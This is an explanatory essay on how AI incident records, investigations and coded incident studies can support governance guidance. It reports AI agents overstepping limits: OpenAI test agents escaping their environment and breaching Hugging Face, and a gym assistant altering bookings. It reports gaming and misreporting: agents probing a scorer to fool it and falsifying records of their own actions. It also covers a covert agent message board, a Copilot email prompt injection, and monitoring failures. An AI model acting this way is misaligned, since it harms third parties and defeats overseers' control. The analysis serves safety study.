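# How evidence from AI incidents and case studies can ground AI governance guidance

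## What counts as empirical evidence for AI governance guidance?

AI governance guidance is written advice or rules on how people should develop, test, deploy or oversee artificial intelligence, including company policies, technical standards and laws. Its writers can draw on formal models, which derive conclusions about risk from stated assumptions, or on empirical evidence of what has happened with AI systems: recorded failures, accounts of real deployments, and tests of earlier rules.

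In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. They want a person to approve any agent action "where the cost of error is high" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The rule sounds sensible, but what evidence could justify it?

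*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint document from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, explains several risks through invented scenarios. In one, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The scenario illustrates the danger, but it is not evidence that this has happened, that it happens often, or that a human approver would have noticed the request about the logs.

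Three months later, on 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to the May guidance and repeated its advice that a person should review and approve what agents do. That advice is now supported by a real incident, though only a single, small one.

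### Three kinds of source

An incident record, such as a write-up of the gym booking, is good evidence of what can go wrong. Since August 2026, it has been clear that agents can break other people's booking rules in practice, not only in thought experiments.

A deployment case study is a detailed account of how one organisation used and governed an AI system, whether or not anything went wrong. It provides evidence of how governance works in practice. For the approval rule, a useful case study would describe who approves requests, how many that person receives a day, and whether they read them. Incident records seldom include these details, because a day when the approver catches every mistake produces no incident.

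An evaluation of a governance measure examines whether people complied with a rule, audit, commitment or practice, and whether outcomes changed as a result. It provides evidence about whether the measure helps. A thousand records of agents deleting files would show that there is a problem worth solving, but not whether human approval solves it.

AI governance guidance often relies on incident records as evidence, probably because they are public and easy to cite. Which events those records include depends on how "incident" is defined.

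### Incidents, near misses and hazards

There is no single definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, uses one of the broader ones. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated in it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental,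 labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), uses a definition that covers sudden, publicly known events that amount to a crisis, an emergency, a loss or a "disruption", whether they caused harm or only could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) presents this definition alongside the other two.

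Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 8. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that it belongs to a class of behaviour that would have caused harm in different surroundings. Under the OECD's definition it is not an incident, because no harm occurred. It would meet AIAAIC's definition if running a red light counts as a "disruption". Legal reporting duties often set a still higher threshold. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

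The Uber case is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards, a wider category that covers any event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident, whether or not there was a close call. The AI Incident Database has a similar category, "issues", for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. One of its examples is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool machine-learning systems, which the editors classed as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

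Atherton and McGregor define near misses narrowly. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. This distinction keeps the collection manageable, but it also leaves out most successes of built-in safeguards, which makes the record a poor basis for deciding which safeguards guidance should recommend.

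Editors often cannot tell whether an event caused harm or was a near miss. Among 100 incidents in one set of classifications on the AI Incident Database's site, coders recorded 41 as having caused harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44.

An incident must also cause enough harm to qualify. The manual excludes "ordinary inconvenience" but includes an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that someone later corrected. An editor could defend either including or excluding the case of the Australian customer who lost a place on a gym waiting list.

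### Where the public databases came from, and how large they are

The AI Incident Database borrowed its basic idea from aviation. *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits much of the improvement in air safety to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents in a shared archive, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The paper qualifies this credit with "in part". Equipment and training also improved over the same decades, and the figure does not separate their effects. The founders also drew on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives every publicly reported software flaw a standard identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

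AI incident reporting differs from aviation reporting in its vocabulary and, more importantly, in how evidence is gathered. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but if it burns them, it is an accident. The OECD uses "incident" for cases where harm has occurred, which is close to the opposite of the aviation usage. The American aviation database combines flight logs with expert investigations of both the technology and the people involved, whereas the AI Incident Database relies on public reports, mainly journalism, and its editors do not investigate.

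Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, backed by over 3,000 reports. The total was about 1,200 in October 2025, and by September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident numbers up to 1697. The highest number is only a rough guide to the total because editors retire duplicates. The growth also includes older events. Incident 1690, added that September, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest local television had reported in October 2022.

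The OECD's monitor is far larger and works differently. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories that mention AI. A small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide.

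In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, roughly eleven times the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database two months earlier. The OECD's total includes hazards, a label its software applies generously, so the ratio doesn't show that the OECD finds eleven times as much harm. One entry is a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Another is a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a proposed law on automated reviews of disability decisions. Both may be important, but neither describes something an AI system did, and the AI Incident Database's editors would by default leave out a forecast like the German one.

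AIAAIC's size is the hardest of the three to determine. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, counted 871 cases gathered between 2019 and 2022, while an undated description on beSpacific, titled *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives a total above 1,000. As its name suggests, the repository also includes controversies, so its total is not a count of harms either.

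Company records can be an order of magnitude larger than public databases. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, when the AI Incident Database had not yet reached incident number 1,700. Anyone who cites a number of "AI incidents" to support a rule should therefore state whose definition produced it. The collections also have gaps, and it is unclear whether anyone can turn their counts into rates.

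### From a record to a tested recommendation

Getting from an event to a rule that deserves confidence takes several steps: a record of the event, a causal account of it, a pattern across similar events, a recommendation, and a test of that recommendation. Each step requires an inference beyond the previous one. The gym booking is a convenient example because the Australian agency went from a news report to advice in a day.

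The AI Incident Database collects publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not rule on whether each claim is true, so a record alone does not establish what happened. It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or a separate one for each family, and there is no obviously right answer. The gym case is simpler because it involves one booking and one displaced customer. The agency relied on ABC's reporting for the facts.

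To decide whether an event belongs in the AI Incident Database, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. That test can show that the AI mattered, but explaining why the assistant acted as it did takes a root-cause analysis, which reconstructs the technical, human and organisational factors that led to the event. The Australian agency described the behaviour as specification gaming, meaning that the agent found a loophole that met the letter of its task but defeated the intention. That may well be right, but the agency also listed ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software as things that make such behaviour more likely, and we can't tell from a short news item which of them was at work in the gym. The remedy depends on the cause. If the user's instruction was loose, an approval step might help. If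 the booking site let any customer edit the waiting list, the gym needs to fix its site, and a dishonest human could have done the same damage. The agency sensibly gave advice to both sides.

Even if the causal account is sound, one case could be a one-off. Justifying a general rule requires reason to think that the same cause is at work elsewhere. That means finding other events, establishing that they resemble this one in relevant respects, and roughly estimating exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. For example, agents may have made a great many gym bookings in August 2026 without incident, and no newspaper would have reported them.

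A pattern of incidents does not establish which remedy to adopt. Lupo's history of road safety gives an example from 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The older approach treated collisions as preventable, and so called for better roads and brakes, driver education and enforcement of traffic rules. Reformers looking at the same deaths assumed that some crashes were unavoidable and asked manufacturers for seat belts and airbags, which moved much of the responsibility from drivers to carmakers. Choosing between the two approaches required more than the death toll, because it also depended on judgments about what was feasible and who ought to bear the cost.

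In May, the agencies recommended human approval of agents' actions. The gym case came in August, so it cannot have been the source of that recommendation. It does lend the recommendation some support, because a kind of failure the agencies had described then occurred in a real case. The support would be stronger if the agencies had said beforehand what they expected to see and how often, since an agency that searches the news for examples of its own warnings will usually find some.

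None of this bears on the last step. ABC's story is about an agent that acted without approval, so we can't learn from it what happens when an agent does ask and a person tired from approving dozens of requests clicks "yes" again. To learn that, someone would have to compare similar tasks with and without the approval step, and count both the harmful actions it stopped and the ones people approved.

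## What can a full investigation of one incident teach?

The news report about the Australian gym did not explain why the assistant took another customer off the waiting list. Investigators usually answer such a question with root-cause analysis, which works backwards from the harm. Aviation has a standard scheme for this, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, with four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, the supervision, and the wider organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a comparable scheme for AI agents.

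### Tracing an AI agent's error to its causes

The analysis begins with the error closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues call this a cognitive error and distinguish four kinds: the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, makes a poor decision, or carries out a plan badly. These terms describe behaviour and don't assume a human-like mind. The gym's assistant may have failed to notice that the place on the list belonged to somebody else, or noticed and removed that person anyway.

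Investigators then turn to contextual factors, the circumstances of that particular task: how the user worded the request, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it. Examples include a vague instruction or a booking page that let any customer edit the waiting list. System factors are more distant causes that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting a model to its tools. System factors are important for guidance because one of them can cause a whole class of incidents.

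The investigators still need records to test their hypotheses. Activity logs contain the prompts, the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In the gym case, they might show whether the assistant's reasoning mentioned the other customer. System documentation and change logs can show whether a recent update altered the agent's behaviour. Tool information would show what the booking site allowed and how the list looked before and after the assistant acted. Investigators may also want to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version and settings, and sometimes direct access to the model.

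A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and logs may be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

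News reports rarely contain any of this. One chatbot in the AI Incident Database made offensive remarks about minority groups, and a classification based on public information listed the cause as "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data that the system learned from. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records could show whether the developer's instructions to human raters had led them to reward the wrong answers. Other possible causes under their scheme include a badly written system prompt or a user who goaded the chatbot. The remarks would look the same to a journalist in every case, but the developer would need to know the cause to decide whether to clean the data, retrain the raters, rewrite the prompt or filter what users type.

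A much better documented case has the same gap. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the commands for its user's instructions or had identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway. They therefore could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

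Investigators with complete access may still be unable to determine what caused an incident. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company had full access to its own records. It still concluded only that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own "may have played a part" in combination.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, took 20 months to complete its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

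The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, so the operator had to intervene.

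The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's control tablet. Interviews alone would not have revealed that this was false. Data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it around that time, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. Guidance based on a news story that stopped there might have told operators to put their phones away, but Uber already had that rule, and the penalty for breaking it was dismissal.

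The investigators then asked why the rule had failed and named three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB traced all three factors to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's testing group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely checked the footage and could not document how often they did. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while its rival Cruise used two. The pedestrian's impaired crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient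 oversight of testing also contributed, according to the NTSB.

Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, which Volvo had built in, whenever Uber's software was driving, because both companies expected the two systems to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the braking would have worked.

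The investigation led to six recommendations. The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. It asked Arizona to require a risk plan from anyone wanting to test such cars, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. In the last two recommendations, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them.

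The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Uber had changed the most, and had done so before the report appeared. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving. The regulators, whose rules would have covered other companies too, were slower. Arizona still had no application process 20 months after the death. NHTSA (2020) replied to the board the following March, but the federal order that came in 2021 required companies to report crashes and did not provide for assessing their safety plans before they test.

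### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

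| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher, on site for six days |
| Period | Events from 20 April 2026 onwards | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July or later |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
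| Subject | Technical causes, the company's response and its plans | What the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together |
| Remedies | A plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response | Out of scope |

METR's position was much weaker than the NTSB's. OpenAI set the dates, added one of the seven questions and could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had marked. It also admitted that, while negotiating the wording, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An agency with a mandate from Congress has less reason to worry about being invited back. OpenAI had no obvious duty to admit METR, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the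 Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules might not cover the internal model involved. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

The earlier warnings are mostly in OpenAI's report, since the period METR covered excluded the first two months. In early August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI staff traced the breach back to 7 May. Three weeks later, the company's timeline started from an earlier date, 20 April, which was 90 days before the alert that prompted a full response. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 30 days, that first trace would have been erased before the alert.

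OpenAI reports that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to a hacking test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an internal service had been compromised at the administrator level. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

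The alarm of 27 June worked. But OpenAI writes that in early July, more than a week after responders had identified the message board, its existence was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Uber had a similar problem. Its cameras recorded distracted operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings.

OpenAI may have had a more direct warning. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's timeline covers technical events, so it would not include emails like these. If the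 account is right, better alerts would fix only part of the problem, because the executives had been warned and decided to carry on.

OpenAI's most useful remedy is to make pausing the default when staff can't quickly rule out a serious alert. Under its new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if the security, safety and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause or end a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR separately proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

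OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that they already had a way of producing the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because if METR is right, the agents weren't looking for the answers and hiding them more carefully would do little to prevent the behavior.

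METR's account is probably the better one on this point, because it draws on the agents' own written reasoning and quotes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quotes almost no reasoning from the models and none from employees. Still, the transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also falsified some record of their own actions, although METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The Tempe investigators had an easier task because they could check Uber's data against records from the Volvo's separate systems.

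Several questions remain open. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue on 27 June, which may be the most important decision for anyone writing guidance. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR had no remit to study how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and locked it. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the reconstruction that Ezell and colleagues recommend for serious cases.

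### From one case to a general rule

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once we know it happened. It is hard to avoid in an investigation, which starts from the outcome. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) accurately states that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. But a report on a breach lists the alerts that came before it and leaves out those that were not followed by a breach. To judge the advice of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts the staff saw that month and how many were harmless.

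The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then responders had found a serious compromise of the company's own systems, and two days is a short time to become confident that they understood it. That criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, and neither does criticism of Uber's decision to remove its second operator, which anyone could have compared at the time with what Cruise was doing.

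Hindsight can also make remedies look more effective than they are. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both claims may be true, but each company revised its system after learning what it had missed, and it is much easier to catch a known failure than a new one. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers had not seen, and would count false alarms.

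A second difficulty is that an incident seldom has a single cause. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In most of Volvo's simulations, the car's factory automatic braking would have done the same with nobody watching the road. Calling one failure the "probable cause" and the others "contributing" is therefore partly a matter of judgment. The failure closest to the harm also isn't necessarily the best one for a rule to address, since it is easier to leave automatic braking switched on than to keep a person attentive to an uneventful road for hours.

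Fixing one flaw may also fail to prevent an incident that has several causes. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had discovered in early July, but the breach still happened because another flaw remained. If the company had published its lessons on 6 July, they would have been correct about the first flaw but would not have prevented the breach.

OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other models. One case isn't enough to establish that this combination is rare, and its individual elements don't look especially unusual. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. The Decoder reported METR's statement that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

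An investigation of one incident also leaves open how far its findings hold elsewhere, which is known as external validity. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The behaviour of these agents is therefore a poor guide to how an office assistant would behave. The failure to pass on a warning probably applies more widely, since Uber had a similar failure eight years earlier with entirely different technology.

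The NTSB handled this problem well. After investigating one crash, it recommended that every developer show how it would deal with inattentive operators, and left the method open rather than calling for two operators in every test car. Such a rule depends less on the details of the original case, but it also lets a company satisfy the regulator with a plan that looks good and does little.

These objections all apply to lessons of the form "do this and you will be safer". A single case is stronger evidence against a claim that some safeguard is sufficient, because one clear counterexample refutes a universal claim, however unusual the circumstances. Before 2018, a company could argue that a trained person at the wheel was enough to make testing safe, but the Tempe crash showed that it wasn't.

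However, a case is evidence about a safeguard only if the safeguard was in place. A defender could reply that the operator was breaking the rules and that an attentive one would have been enough. The crash doesn't refute that narrower claim, but the claim is much less useful to a regulator, who would then have to ask how the company keeps its operators attentive. Similarly, the events of July 2026 refute the idea that OpenAI's isolated test environment, alerts and on-call staff were enough to contain its models. They don't show whether monitoring the models' reasoning would have been enough, because OpenAI had mostly used such monitoring on its internal coding agents and not on research tests like these.

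A single case is also more informative when it contradicts what informed people expected. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A surprise that large is a good reason to raise an estimate of the risk, but working out how much to raise it would require knowing how many comparable tests had run without trouble.

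## What patterns have studies of many incidents found?

An investigation can explain one failure in detail, but only a collection of incidents can show that the failure recurs. Researchers who study collections choose which incidents to include, code each one by features such as cause and harm, check whether different people assign the same codes, and then count and compare. Their choices along the way can change the results considerably.

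### From news reports to codes

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC's repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. It left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles the monitor's data and its definition of an incident is broader. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD.

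*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) started with 622 AIAAIC reports dated 2023 or 2024 and selected the 210 labelled as privacy or ethical issues. After some additions and further screening, 202 remained. The researchers also checked 20 of the unlabelled reports and found that 12 met their definitions. If that share held for the other unlabelled reports, the labelled set left out more relevant incidents than it included. The researchers kept to the labelled set because the 12 showed similar themes. That similarity is a fair reason to trust their list of incident types, but a weaker reason to trust their percentages.

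Researchers next code the incidents using a taxonomy, a set of defined categories. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies of cause from taxonomies of harm. One taxonomy of cause, called Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies incidents by the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail. The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. The AI Incident Database hosts both taxonomies, though nobody has applied either to all of its incidents.

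Coding an incident's harm helps guidance writers identify who needs protection, and coding its cause suggests where to intervene. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, since nobody was physically injured. They coded the cause as a reliability failure, and noted separately that nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. Another coder could reasonably have made the missing check the main cause. Jiao and colleagues themselves call the model's error "ordinary" and recommend changes to how schools assess such systems and plan for their mistakes, but their count still records the incident as a technical failure.

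### Why reasonable coders disagree

Causes tend to be harder to code than harms because news reports seldom explain how a system worked. Jiao and colleagues measured this by checking how far their two coders agreed on 150 randomly chosen incidents before discussing their differences. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

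The coders' agreement scored 0.73 on categories of harm and 0.67 on causes, so they disagreed about causes roughly a third as often as chance would predict. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional. In many studies, including that of Li and colleagues, coders discuss each disagreement until they agree. This gives a cleaner dataset, but readers can't tell from the agreed codes alone how often the coders had differed.

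Coders' backgrounds also affect how they classify incidents. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the researchers coded the same five cases. They disagreed most about harm, a subject two of them knew much less about than the third. Better definitions and examples help, but Paeth and colleagues found that they don't remove the variation, partly because coders draw on their own cultural and personal experience.

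*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) proposes that when coders have little technical information about an incident, they infer a likely cause from the labels on earlier incidents and general technical knowledge. They can mark such a cause as "potential" rather than "known". This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis about one incident, but if coders infer a cause because earlier incidents had it, the new label is not independent evidence that the cause recurs. Anyone counting labels should therefore leave out the "potential" ones.

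Language models now do much of this coding. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models independently classify 6,639 incidents and treated those where all three chose different categories as ambiguous. This method finds hard cases with little effort, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining codes are right, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

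### What caused the incidents?

The results of three of these studies look similar at first. Coders attributed most incidents to what people and organisations did with AI, and relatively few to a fault in the technology.

| Sample | Causes allowed per incident | Technical faults | Organisations, design or setting | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 499 generative AI incidents | All that apply | 24% | 22% | 60% |
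| 202 privacy and ethical incidents | All that apply | 12% | 58% | 34% |
| 1,331 incidents involving children | One | 15% | 59% | 22% |

The studies define their categories differently, so the columns match only roughly. Li and colleagues count a system's failure to comply with contextual norms, such as producing gibberish, as a development problem. Jiao and colleagues put violations of contextual norms under deployment, where they are the largest single cause, with 398 incidents. One of these involved My AI, a chatbot in Snap's app that discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A coder could reasonably call that a fault in the model. Moving the whole category would raise the technical share from 15% to 45% and cut the deployment share from 59% to 29%. The two definitions aren't identical, and many of the 398 incidents probably do belong under deployment.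 Still, the claim that children's incidents seldom come from the model depends heavily on how this one category is classified.

A pattern can also result from how the incidents were chosen. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that the most common organisational cause was a failure to inform people or obtain their consent, which is unsurprising in a set of incidents chosen largely because somebody had labelled them as privacy issues. Some of the study's other codes are debatable. When more than 56,000 parents opposed South Korea's plan for AI textbooks, the coders listed the public's lack of trust as the cause of the incident, although the parents might have named the plan itself.

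Malicious use was the most common cause of generative AI incidents, with 198 cases (40%). Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, caused 56 cases. Most of the people harmed had not used the AI system. Li and colleagues contrast these findings with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since it is now easy to make a deepfake of a stranger, but the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents, so method may explain part of the gap.

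Li and colleagues draw three recommendations from their results, and the data support them unevenly:

- **Teach the public how AI works.** Some incidents fit this well, such as that of a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases and said she hadn't known that ChatGPT could make things up. But only 23 incidents involved improper use of this kind, and somebody who sets out to defraud or humiliate another person doesn't do so for lack of AI literacy.
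- **Look harder at openly released models, and restrict tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.** Wherever the researchers could identify the model behind a "nudification" tool, it was an open one. They describe the wider claim, that most egregious applications use open models, as conjecture. Their incidents also contain no information about the legitimate uses that a restriction might block.
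- **Track where content comes from and detect synthetic content.** This could help when the harm depends on deception, as with a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the American stock market. It would do much less for somebody whose classmates circulate a fake nude image that they already know is fake.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* recommends compulsory disclosure of AI incidents, modelled partly on the European Union's rule that organisations must report certain data breaches within 72 hours. Across the 202 incidents in the study, developers and the organisations using the systems each made fewer than 5% of the disclosures. This is decent evidence that the public seldom learns of such incidents from the companies involved, although a repository of public reports would miss anything a company had told a regulator in confidence. None of the incidents tested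 whether a legal duty to disclose would produce candid and useful reports.

### When an incident recurs

The study also calls for stronger protection of children, partly because children were the targets in all seven of its incidents that combined non-consensual imagery with harassment. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they show that the problem recurs.

Two of the best-known cases came to light in 2023. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. Students in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly did much the same. The Westfield police never recovered the images, so the evidence there comes from students and staff who said they had seen them. Even with that doubt, cases at schools on two continents are good evidence that this kind of abuse is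 not confined to one place.

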